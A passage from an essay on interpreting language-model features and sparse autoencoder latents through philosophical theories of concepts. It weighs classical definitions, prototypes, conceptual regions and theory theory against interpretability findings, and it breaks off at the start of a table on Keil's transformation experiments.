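To decide whether the "do it yourself" neuron has one meaning, a classical theorist would look for a definition that covers everything the neuron responds to. On the classical theory, a concept such as BACHELOR consists of simpler concepts, here UNMARRIED, MALE and ADULT. Each is a necessary condition for being a bachelor, and together they are sufficient. As Laurence and Margolis recount, parts of the theory date back to antiquity, and it faced no serious challenge in philosophy until the 1950s or in psychology until the 1970s.

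### One list of conditions for three purposes

The theory lasted partly because one list of conditions explained learning, categorization and reference together. A child could learn a concept by putting its conditions together. The psychologist Eve Clark proposed in 1973 that a child's first concept for "brother" contains only MALE and NOT ADULT, which doesn't yet distinguish brothers from boys. The child later drops NOT ADULT and adds SIBLING. To categorize someone, a thinker checks each condition on the same list. And the concept refers to whatever meets the conditions, whether or not anyone has checked, so somebody who takes a married man for a bachelor is mistaken.

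The list also explains why we can infer that Smith is a man if we know he is a bachelor, without surveying bachelors. It suited conceptual analysis, an old philosophical method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the theory's attractions. In this method, a philosopher proposes a definition, and others try to imagine a case that meets the definition but falls outside the concept, or one that falls under the concept but doesn't meet the definition.

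### Why so few definitions survived

The method has refuted definitions far more often than it has established them. Philosophers had long defined knowledge as justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a later example of the same kind, Henry turns on the television, sees McEnroe win what seems to be this year's Wimbledon final, and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. The cameras have failed and the broadcaster is showing last year's match, but at that moment McEnroe is winning this year's final too. Henry's belief is true and justified, yet few people would call it knowledge. Philosophers have since added conditions, but none of the resulting definitions has won general acceptance.

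Ordinary concepts are no easier to define. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that GAME has no definition. Not all games involve competition, since one can play patience alone, and not all have winners, since a child can play by throwing a ball against a wall and catching it. Jerry Fodor tried to define the verb "paint" using the noun. Covering something with paint isn't enough, because an exploding paint factory covers the spectators without painting them. If we require an agent, the definition still fits someone who kicks over a bucket and covers a pair of new shoes with paint. If we also require intention, it still fits Michelangelo, who deliberately covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Even the definition of BACHELOR is open to dispute, since many people hesitate to call the Pope a bachelor.

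None of this proves that the definitions don't exist. Laurence and Margolis note that finding one may be harder than anyone supposed, and people can follow rules that they can't state, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Some of the counterexamples may also be weaker than they look. It sounds odd to say that Michelangelo painted his brush when he dipped it in paint, but it could still be true. These points leave the classical theory possible, but they give us no reason to think that any particular concept has a definition. A classical theorist must also explain why people find some birds more typical than others if all birds meet the same conditions.

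W. V. O. Quine raised a more basic objection. If UNMARRIED is part of BACHELOR, then "bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean. Quine doubted that any statement is analytic. Scientists never test a belief alone, because they can always save it by giving up another. For example, opponents of Copernicus pointed out that the stars don't appear to shift during the year, but he could still hold that the earth moves by giving up the belief that the stars are close. Quine concluded that any belief can be revised, including those that look like definitions. If he was right, nothing separates the conditions in a definition from other things that everyone believes.

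Laurence and Margolis think this argument proves less than many philosophers suppose. It works against the idea that some truths are certain before any investigation. But a statement could be true because of its meaning even if we had to discover that by investigation and sometimes got it wrong. Suppose someone sincerely says, "I killed my father, but he isn't dead or dying." We would naturally conclude that this person means something else by "kill", whatever the facts turn out to be. How many such truths there are remains an empirical question.

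### Scoring a label by precision and recall

In one sense, every latent already has a definition, because the autoencoder sets a necessary and sufficient numerical condition for it to be active. A researcher who reads the label "bird" as a definition makes a much stronger claim, that the latent is active when, and only when, the text is about birds. Being about birds isn't necessary if the latent is active on other texts, and it isn't sufficient if the latent is inactive on some texts about birds. Beckmann and Queloz's specificity and sensitivity measure how close the label comes to being necessary and sufficient, respectively. These measures are usually called precision ($P$), the share of passages activating the latent that are about birds, and recall ($R$), the share of passages about birds that activate the latent.

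In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 passages are about birds. The feature is active on 180 passages, 150 of which are about birds. Its precision is 150/180, or 0.83, and its recall is 150/200, or 0.75. It is wrongly active on 30 passages and misses 50, so it classifies 9,920 passages correctly, an accuracy of 99.2%. That figure obscures the errors because so few passages are about birds that a feature that was never active would still be 98% accurate.

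All these figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count. Suppose the numbers above come from a threshold of 2. The other rows of this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Active passages | Of these, about birds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 380 | 190 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 180 | 150 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

A higher threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually raises precision. But the researcher chose the threshold, and nothing so far shows that the model uses one. Later layers receive the feature's direction multiplied by its strength, so strengths of 1.9 and 2.1 have nearly the same direct effect even though a threshold of 2 separates them. One could test for a real cutoff by raising the strength gradually and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes abruptly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point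 out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that in autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest latents, a latent with a positive reading can still drop out because others rank higher. Whether it is active therefore depends on what else is in the text.

Even perfect scores wouldn't show which definition is right, because labels with the same extension, such as "gold" and "element with atomic number 79", would get identical scores. A version of Quine's problem also arises if every bird passage in the sample mentions wings and no other passage does, because we then can't tell from the scores whether wings are part of the definition or just always accompany birds.

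Neither score is enough alone. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron for pets and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) Researchers who check a label only against the strongest examples measure only precision, so they can't tell "pet" from "animal".

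Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring methods gave lower scores when half of the correct concept labels were randomly removed or as many wrong ones were added. One method that passed is F1, which combines the two measures as $2PR/(P+R)$ and gives 0.79 in the invented bird case. Correlation with the neuron's activation strength also passed, and it was better than F1 at picking the right label for neurons whose function was already known. The researchers suggest that using a threshold discards useful information.

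*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures recall by having a language model read 15 texts that activated a latent and write ten similar ones. Most latents had high recall. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. So a label can look like a definition even when the latent is active on only some of the texts the label describes. This sometimes happens because of feature absorption, in which a narrower latent activates instead on some of those texts. The study left out latents that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples.

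### Writing labels in a structured language

Exact conditions are hard to state in ordinary English. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe an early project that labelled 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for predicting the neuron's activity. Newer methods often produce labels that read like definitions. According to one label in *NeuronScope* (2026), a neuron responds only to "be" as the main verb of a declarative sentence or formal assertion, but two readers could disagree about which assertions are formal.

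Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this vagueness in *Semantic Regexes*. Programmers use regular expressions to search text for exact patterns, and semantic regexes extend the idea to meaning. A "symbol" matches an exact string, such as "color". A "lexeme" matches every form of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring". A "field" matches anything in a category, so the field for colours matches "red" and "blue". A description can put these in sequence, allow alternatives, make one optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context. For example, a pattern for "green" restricted to politics would match "Green Party" but not "green apple".

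Boggust and colleagues developed the language by going through thousands of features by hand. To test it, they had GPT-4o-mini use it to describe 100 latents from each layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and then score the descriptions. They did the same with two methods that produce plain English. These are average scores for the structured descriptions and for the better plain-English method, using the smaller of two autoencoders for Gemma.

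| Test | GPT-2: structured | GPT-2: plain | Gemma: structured | Gemma: plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts written from the description activate the latent | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| The description picks out activating texts | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| It ranks activating texts above random ones | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| It fits what the model writes when the latent is strengthened | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

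Boggust and colleagues conclude that structured descriptions are as accurate as plain English, but this holds only on the first test when the comparison is with the better plain-English method. Descriptions that are too narrow would produce this pattern, since texts written to fit them would activate the latent but many other activating texts wouldn't fit. Another possible reason is that the scoring model had only a brief introduction to the new language. But when Boggust and colleagues repeated part of the study with the more capable GPT-4o, the structured descriptions still scored lower on the second test, at 0.82 compared with 0.86.

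The structured language also makes duplicate features easier to spot. Different examples of the same latent led to identical descriptions 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the two plain-English methods. Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write phrases that would or wouldn't activate 12 latents. On nine of them, the experts did at least as well with structured descriptions as with plain-English ones. One latent responded to any form of "expect" followed by "to". Its plain-English label added that the phrase indicates anticipation, which misled a participant into thinking that a sentence about the phrase itself wouldn't activate the latent. But for a latent that responded to days of the week in full sentences, the structured description gave too little detail, and many participants wrote only "Monday" instead of a full sentence.

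### Which features come closest to rules

Features for particular tokens and word forms come closest to definitions, because a simple program could check the condition. But a field such as colour leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as a colour. John Locke's definition of LIE has a similar problem, because it relies on speakers, affirmation and signs that stand for ideas, none of which is any easier to define. Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions needed more components and more fields in later layers, so rule-like features seem to be more common early in a model.

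*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) classifies latents as surface rules or concepts. The classifier receives ten strong activations of a latent. It labels the latent a surface rule if one rule about tokens, fixed phrases, punctuation, markup or code spelling explains at least eight of them. It labels the latent a concept if no surface rule is enough and one coherent idea best explains at least six. This is a sensible way to find meaningful latents, but the idea doesn't define the concept, because up to four of the ten examples may not fit it.

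Code syntax provides the clearest cases because programming languages have exact rules. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained on Python with most of their weights fixed at zero, a constraint that makes their circuits simpler and that ordinary models don't have. One of these models needs only 12 nodes and 9 connections to close a string with the right quotation mark. Part of the circuit detects the opening mark, another part registers whether it is single or double, and an attention step carries that information to the end of the string. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), attaches conditions such as "inside double-quoted span" to single weights of the quote detectors, and several of these conditions score 0.99 or 1 out of 1.

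*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes features in GPT-2 small with rules such as "active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier". Most features needed around 100 of these rules joined by "or", and the rules fit less well in later layers. Some features also depended on what was missing or on how often a word appeared. One responded to web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" was in the text, which its strongest examples wouldn't show. A long enough list of alternatives can fit almost anything. One of Boggust and colleagues' descriptions amounts to "clothing or Ernest", which may be accurate but doesn't identify anything the cases have in common.

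A sharp definition, such as "begins with b", also doesn't guarantee that the model has a matching feature. In 36 autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues looked for the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with a given letter. That latent matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latents for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule written for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so a label can pass a test that looks fair and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues think the real condition is roughly "the letter near the start".

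Several latents together may pick out a concept that no single latent does. Zhang and colleagues also count a group of latents as active only when all of them are, just as BACHELOR applies only to someone who meets every condition. On photographs, one latent identified tench, a fish, with an F1 of 0.446, and five together reached 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, three latents raised the score only from 0.541 to 0.590. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers a similar view of word meaning, in which "king" combines features such as masculine, royal and leader, but defends a rival view. The latents in Zhang and colleagues' groups needn't be conditions of that kind. Each one rules out some unwanted cases but may also be active on many unrelated things. A group can therefore closely match a concept's extension without containing anything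 that a classical theorist would recognize as the concept's definition.

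## Reading a feature as a prototype or a region

A prototype theorist can accept a group of latents that matches a concept's extension without defining it. For BIRD, the typical properties might be having feathers, flying, singing and being small, but none of them is required. The idea goes back to Wittgenstein, who said that games, like members of a family, resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one trait. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch turned it into a research programme.

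### Rosch's experiments

Rosch asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how good an example of a category various items were. People rated robins as typical birds and bats as very poor examples, and oranges as typical fruit and squashes as less typical. The ratings also predict how people do on other tasks. For example, people rate apples as more typical fruit than plums, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they are also quicker to judge that apples are fruit.

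In 1975 Rosch and Carolyn Mervis proposed an explanation. They had people list the properties of each item in a category, and gave each property a weight equal to the number of items that had it. An item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its properties:

$$S(i) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, n_j, \qquad n_j = \sum_k a_{kj}.$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if item $i$ has property $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, so $n_j$ counts the items with property $j$. Suppose a category contains only the robin, sparrow, eagle and penguin. All four have feathers, all but the penguin fly, and only the robin and sparrow sing and are small. The robin scores 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, the eagle 4 + 3 = 7, and the penguin 4. Rosch and Mervis found that these scores correlated strongly with typicality ratings, so the most typical members of a category seem to have the most in common with the other members.

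This doesn't show that anyone stores a summary of the typical bird. According to exemplar theory, a rival account, people remember individual birds and judge a new animal by its total similarity to them. A robin resembles many remembered birds, so it will seem typical even if no prototype exists. The two accounts predict different judgments when a category has more than one cluster. If someone has seen only small metal spoons and large wooden ones, a medium-sized spoon of mixed material would be close to the average but unlike any spoon they remember.

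A single latent can only summarize a category, because its encoder row is one vector and cannot store a list of examples. Several narrow latents could work more like stored examples. When an autoencoder replaces a "dog" latent with one for greyhounds and another for terriers, for instance, the category "dog" may be represented only by their joint activity.

### Pet fish and altered dogs

Critics of prototype theory often point to PET FISH. People think of a typical pet fish as brightly coloured, but bright colours are typical neither of pets nor of fish. The same problem appears with numerical typicality scores. Suppose a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet, since it isn't furry or affectionate, and 0.5 as a fish. Taking the lower score gives 0.3, averaging gives 0.4 and multiplying gives 0.15, yet a guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish. Other complex concepts have no prototype. The Stanford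 Encyclopedia's example is CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY, which anyone can understand without knowing what such chairs are typically like.

Defenders can reply that people get "brightly coloured" from having seen aquariums, and use what they know to adjust whatever combining the two prototypes first suggests. This is plausible for PET FISH, but if it is right, the prototypes of the parts don't determine the prototype of the whole. It also doesn't explain how people understand the phrase about chairs.

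The other main objection is that resembling a prototype doesn't always make something a member of the category. If a surgeon alters a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog, even though it now looks much closer to the raccoon prototype. One reply is that prototypes guide only quick judgments, and that each concept also has a core, which guides more careful judgments and is used when concepts are combined. But if the core is a definition, the difficulties of the classical theory return. A more popular proposal is that the core is a small theory of the category, perhaps including a hidden essence.

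Both objections are strong against the claim that a concept is only a prototype, but much weaker against the claim that people have prototypes and use them. The evidence on typicality supports this second claim, whatever determines which things fall under a concept. Likewise, a latent could measure how closely something resembles a typical bird without determining what counts as a bird for the model.

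### What graded activation can show

A prototype rule adds up the weights of the properties something has and compares the total with a threshold. A latent's encoder does nearly the same with the entries of the activation. So every latent has roughly the form of a prototype, whatever it responds to, and we can't infer its content from that form alone.

If a "bird" latent represents a prototype, it should be more active on robins than on penguins, and barely active on bats. But other things could produce the same order. Robins may appear more often than other birds in the training text. Activation might also reflect the model's confidence that a passage is about a bird. The word "crane" alone is weak evidence of a bird because it may refer to a machine. The sentence "the crane laid two eggs" is much stronger evidence, though cranes are no more typical of birds than before. Templeton and colleagues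 faced this ambiguity when they found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent was weakly active on other bridges.

A researcher could separate typicality from frequency by choosing birds that are high in one and low in the other, and putting each name in a sentence that makes clear it refers to a bird. These are the predictions for four such birds.

| Bird | Typical? | Common in text? | If typicality sets the strength | If frequency sets the strength |
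|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | yes | yes | strong | strong |
| penguin | no | yes | weak | strong |
| siskin | yes | no | strong | weak |
| cassowary | no | no | weak | weak |

The texts that activate the feature most strongly would probably be mostly about robins under either explanation. Only texts about penguins and siskins (small songbirds) can distinguish between the two.

Even if a latent's activation did follow typicality, that wouldn't prove that the concept has a prototype structure. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although "odd" has an exact definition. A latent's activation might be graded in the same way while another part of the model applied a strict rule.

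Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, built prototypes into a language model by replacing its last stage with a bank of learned vectors. At each position, the model compares its final activation with all the vectors and keeps the few closest to it in direction. It then adds their contributions to the prediction, along with a remainder that the vectors don't explain. Extra terms in training pull every vector towards activations that real text produces, so each one ends up near the centre of a cluster of similar contexts. Models of up to 1.6 billion parameters either did better than ordinary models of the same size or came within 2.5 percentage points of their average accuracy. Ley and colleagues point out that nothing in an ordinary sparse dictionary keeps its directions close to real activations. A latent's direction may therefore help rebuild activations without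 resembling any typical case.

### Human typicality in models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison with Rosch's data. They combined two of Rosch's datasets with one that Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published in 1978, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories with human typicality ratings. They took the vectors for these items from more than 40 models, using both the table that converts tokens to vectors and the later layers.

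They first sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, and measured agreement with adjusted mutual information. Let $M$ be the mutual information between the human grouping and the model's, $M_0$ the average that random groupings of the same sizes would give, and $H$ the uncertainty of whichever grouping is more uncertain. Then

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{M - M_0}{H - M_0}.$$

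This measure equals 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It averaged about 0.45 for the vectors from the initial table and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters and was trained to fill in missing words, reached 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

For typicality, they measured the cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length one) between the vector for each item and the vector for its category word, such as "robin" and "bird". They ranked the items by similarity and compared this ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse. BERT reached 0.38, but most models were below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality than the initial vectors.

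Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. They also find that the models' clusters are more efficient than human categories, but I would put less weight on this finding. Their measure of efficiency depends partly on how far items lie from the centre of their group in the model's own space. Their clustering method chooses groups to minimise that distance, so human categories were very unlikely to score better.

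Latents might be expected to do better, since researchers value them for standing for recognizable things. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this in August 2026 with the same items and ratings. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on it. To compare two words, they used Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active on both words divided by the number active on at least one:

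$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If "robin" activates four latents, "bird" activates three, and they share two, the similarity is 2/5, or 0.4. This table gives each model's agreement with human categories at its best layer, first for cosine similarity between activations and then for sets of latents. The ranges cover different autoencoders for the same model.

| Model | Activations | Sets of latents |
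|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27–0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Sets of latents recover human categories about as well as activations at best, and often less well. They almost completely fail to predict human typicality ratings, with rank correlations that vary around zero from one category to the next, across models, layers and types of autoencoder. The sets agree much better, though not perfectly, with the similarities between the model's activations at the same layer. In a separate experiment, Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective to a noun switches off many of the latents that the noun alone activates, which may be one reason overlap is a poor guide to meaning.

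The exact figures call for caution. For vectors from the initial table, Bolik and colleagues report agreement of only 0.06 to 0.12 with human categories. They describe this as consistent with the earlier study, although the average there was about 0.45. The two teams used different clustering methods and mostly different models, but a gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on how they are measured.

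### Whose prototypes are missing

These results count against the idea that models reproduce human typicality in the similarities between words, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models have prototypes of their own. A model that learned about birds from text might centre its concept of a bird somewhere other than the robin, perhaps near eagles or chickens, since people write about animals for reasons that have little to do with typicality. The concept could then have a prototype structure and still show no correlation with Rosch's ratings.

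Both studies compared each item with the category word rather than with the category's centre. The vector for "bird" need not lie in the middle of the vectors for particular birds. "Bird" is a more general word that occurs in different sentences, which could hide any order among the birds themselves.

The experiment with latents is also limited because Bolik and colleagues recorded only whether each latent was active, while prototype theory leads us to expect differences in how strongly a "bird" latent responds. The autoencoders behind their main results have about 60 to 150 active latents per token, so a single "bird" latent would hardly affect the overlap between two sets of active latents. Even if the strength of its response matched human typicality exactly, the correlations might still be near zero.

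A better test would adapt Rosch and Mervis's method. A researcher could treat latents as the properties in their formula, count how many birds activate each latent, and score each bird by adding up the counts for the latents it activates. If the birds with the highest scores were the ones the model most readily called birds, with frequency held constant, that would be evidence of a prototype in the model, whether or not people shared it. The researcher could then check whether a single "bird" latent activated more strongly for birds with higher scores.

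### Concepts as regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave prototypes a geometric form in his theory of conceptual spaces, which he set out in a 2000 book. The dimensions of such a space are ways things can be alike or different, such as hue, size or temperature. A concept is a convex region of the space, which means that anything between two of its members is also a member. For example, if two shades are red, every shade between them is red too. The prototype is a central point of the region, and things closer to it are more typical.

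One way to get such regions is to start with the prototypes and assign every point to the nearest. A point $x$ is closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ if $\lVert x-p\rVert^2 < \lVert x-q\rVert^2$. Expanding both sides and cancelling $x \cdot x$ leaves

$$2\,(q-p)\cdot x < \lVert q\rVert^2 - \lVert p\rVert^2.$$

Under Euclidean distance, a point is closer to the prototype $p$ than to a rival when its projection onto a single direction passes a threshold, so the boundary between the two prototypes is flat. The region around $p$ is where this condition holds for every rival, which makes the region convex. On this account, a penguin can be a poor example of a bird and still definitely be one, because it lies far from the bird prototype but even farther from all the others.

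A single latent can draw one of these boundaries, but it can't mark the centre of a region. If the bird prototype is at (1, 0), the mammal prototype at (−1, 0) and a penguin at (0.3, 0.5), a latent that reads the direction (1, 0) gives the typical bird a strength of 1 and the penguin 0.3, which fits prototype theory. But it gives a strength of 5 to the point (5, 0), which is more than four times as far from the bird prototype as the penguin is. On a region reading, pushing an activation far enough past the typical value should make it a worse example of the concept. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, however, the model still produced text about the bridge at ten times the latent's normal maximum. That fits a direction better than a bounded region, although such an extreme setting may reveal little about how the model normally works.

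### What one direction misses

Some features can't be read along one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues described circles on which a model arranges the days of the week in order. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, because they are then two separate features. Dog breed is also reducible if each breed has its own direction and no dog has two breeds. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other under any rotation.

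Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping latents with similar directions and examining the shapes each group could reconstruct. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, but few other shapes they could interpret. They then tested whether models use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. When they changed the position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activation at the word for the day to its average, the answer shifted almost as much as when they replaced the whole activation. This worked in the early layers, before the model copied the day to the end of the question. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 correctly, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate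 with it.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Reading along Monday's direction gives these values.

| Day | Reading |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A researcher who looked only at this direction might conclude that Tuesday is a fairly typical example of Monday. They couldn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, or work out which day comes next. Steering has a similar problem. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding 0.9 times Monday's direction moves it to (0, 0.43), which is well inside the circle and not close to any day.

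Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more shapes of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold here is a curve or surface that activations for one concept seem to lie on, though the researchers admit the term is partly aspirational. Temperatures and ages lie along curves, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's output smoothly.

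An autoencoder could represent such a shape in two ways. A few latents could span the whole space that contains the curve, all of them active together and changing in strength along it. Or each latent could cover its own patch of the curve. The autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained mixed the two untidily. Many latents had overlapping patches, and rebuilding a curve took far more latents than the curve has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some latents peaked every ten years at the same final digit, and others carried information about the decade.

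Activation can also be graded without reflecting typicality when a latent covers a patch. Such a latent closely resembles a prototype because it is most active at one value and gradually weaker on either side. But on a temperature curve, a latent labelled "mild weather" may fade at higher temperatures because the next latent covers them, without the model treating those temperatures as poor examples of anything.

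The shapes of the patches also depend on the autoencoder. When Bhalla and colleagues coloured points in the space of weekdays by their most active latent, some designs divided the space by angle and others along straight lines. This fits the argument in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that each type of autoencoder is built on an assumption about how a model arranges concepts, which affects what it can detect. Tidy convex patches may therefore reflect the autoencoder's design rather than how the model arranges concepts.

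To recover a whole shape, a researcher has to find out which latents belong together. Similar directions turned out to be a poor guide, since latents at opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active at the same time, using a model from physics:

$$\log p(u) = c + \sum_i b_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, u_i u_j.$$

Here $p(u)$ is the probability of a particular pattern of active and inactive latents, and $c$ is a constant. Each $u_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, $b_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall, and $w_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$. A strongly negative link counts as evidence that two latents belong together, as a positive one does, because latents for neighbouring patches tend to exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature,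 colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, concerning how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still regard the method as a workaround until someone designs an autoencoder to find shapes directly.

### How to test a region

Finding a curve through known points doesn't show that the stretches between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that they do for weekdays, since "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifted it towards Wednesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this much more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

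They first moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Steering at a layer close to the output gave a much smoother result, so smooth steering may only reflect how few layers are left to respond. They also measured how sensitive later layers are to small changes at each point. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days and along lines running outwards from them, like the spokes of a wheel.

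Gupta and colleagues then looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle, but giving a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction off the circle shifted it by one to two hours. In natural text, activations for one day were widely scattered, but most of that scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained.

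Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the sentence became less definite. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre. A latent for Monday's direction would activate more weakly on such a sentence, and a prototype theorist might take that as a sign of an untypical Monday when it reflects only uncertainty about the day.

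The days of the week therefore look like seven regions in a meaningful order, with nothing between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign of a meaningful region, and that part of the pattern comes from the model's tendency to output day names. The days of the week are also an easy place to find discrete regions, because no day falls between Monday and Tuesday.

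The same approach could work for BIRD. A researcher would put many animal names into the same sentences, subtract the shift they share, and check whether points between robin and penguin lead the model to write about feathers and eggs. Text should also sometimes produce activations near those points, because otherwise they may not represent anything in the model. Finding a convex region that contains all the birds and nothing else isn't enough, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 50 words from almost any 1,000 others, even if the 50 are unrelated. The region has to lie in a few dimensions chosen beforehand, or include birds that the researcher didn't use to find it.

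Colour would be an even better test, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work, because there are shades between blue and green and people have names for some of them. If text about teal produces activations between those for blue and green, and steering to that region early in the model makes it write about teal, the points in between have a meaning of their own. If the model instead switches abruptly from blue to green, the smooth surface that Bhalla and colleagues found would be an orderly arrangement of separate points, like the circle of weekdays.

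## Reading a feature as part of an explanatory theory

A region in activation space groups things by how alike they are, so it would put a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon among the raccoons. According to the theory theory, people still count the animal as a dog because the surgery changed only its looks. They believe that something hidden, such as its parentage or insides, makes it a dog and normally causes it to look like one. A "dog" feature that worked this way would respond to what a text implies about an animal's nature, even when the text says the animal looks like a different kind.

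### Sorting by hidden causes

Murphy and Medin doubted that similarity holds a concept together, partly because similarity is too easy to find. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than ten tons, but nobody groups them together for that, because it explains nothing. People also apply a concept to something when doing so would explain what they see. If a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we may conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump, even though nobody's concept of drunkenness includes jumping into pools.

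Susan Gelman describes children as essentialists, who expect members of a kind to share a hidden nature that produces their visible properties. She found signs of this in a 1986 study with Ellen Markman. Four-year-olds learned one fact about a flamingo and a different fact about a bat, then had to say which was true of a blackbird that looked much more like the bat. They more often chose the flamingo fact, since flamingos and blackbirds are both birds.

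Frank Keil published experiments in 1989 that tested whether children decide what something is by its looks or by its hidden nature. Children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade (roughly five, seven and nine years old) heard that doctors had dyed a raccoon black, given it a white stripe and put a sac of smelly stuff inside it. They saw a picture of the result, which looked like a skunk, and had to say which animal it was. In other stories, scientists discovered that an animal that looked like a horse had the insides, parents and offspring of a cow, or someone rebuilt a coffeepot as a bird feeder.

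| Story | Kindergarten | Second grade | Fourth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
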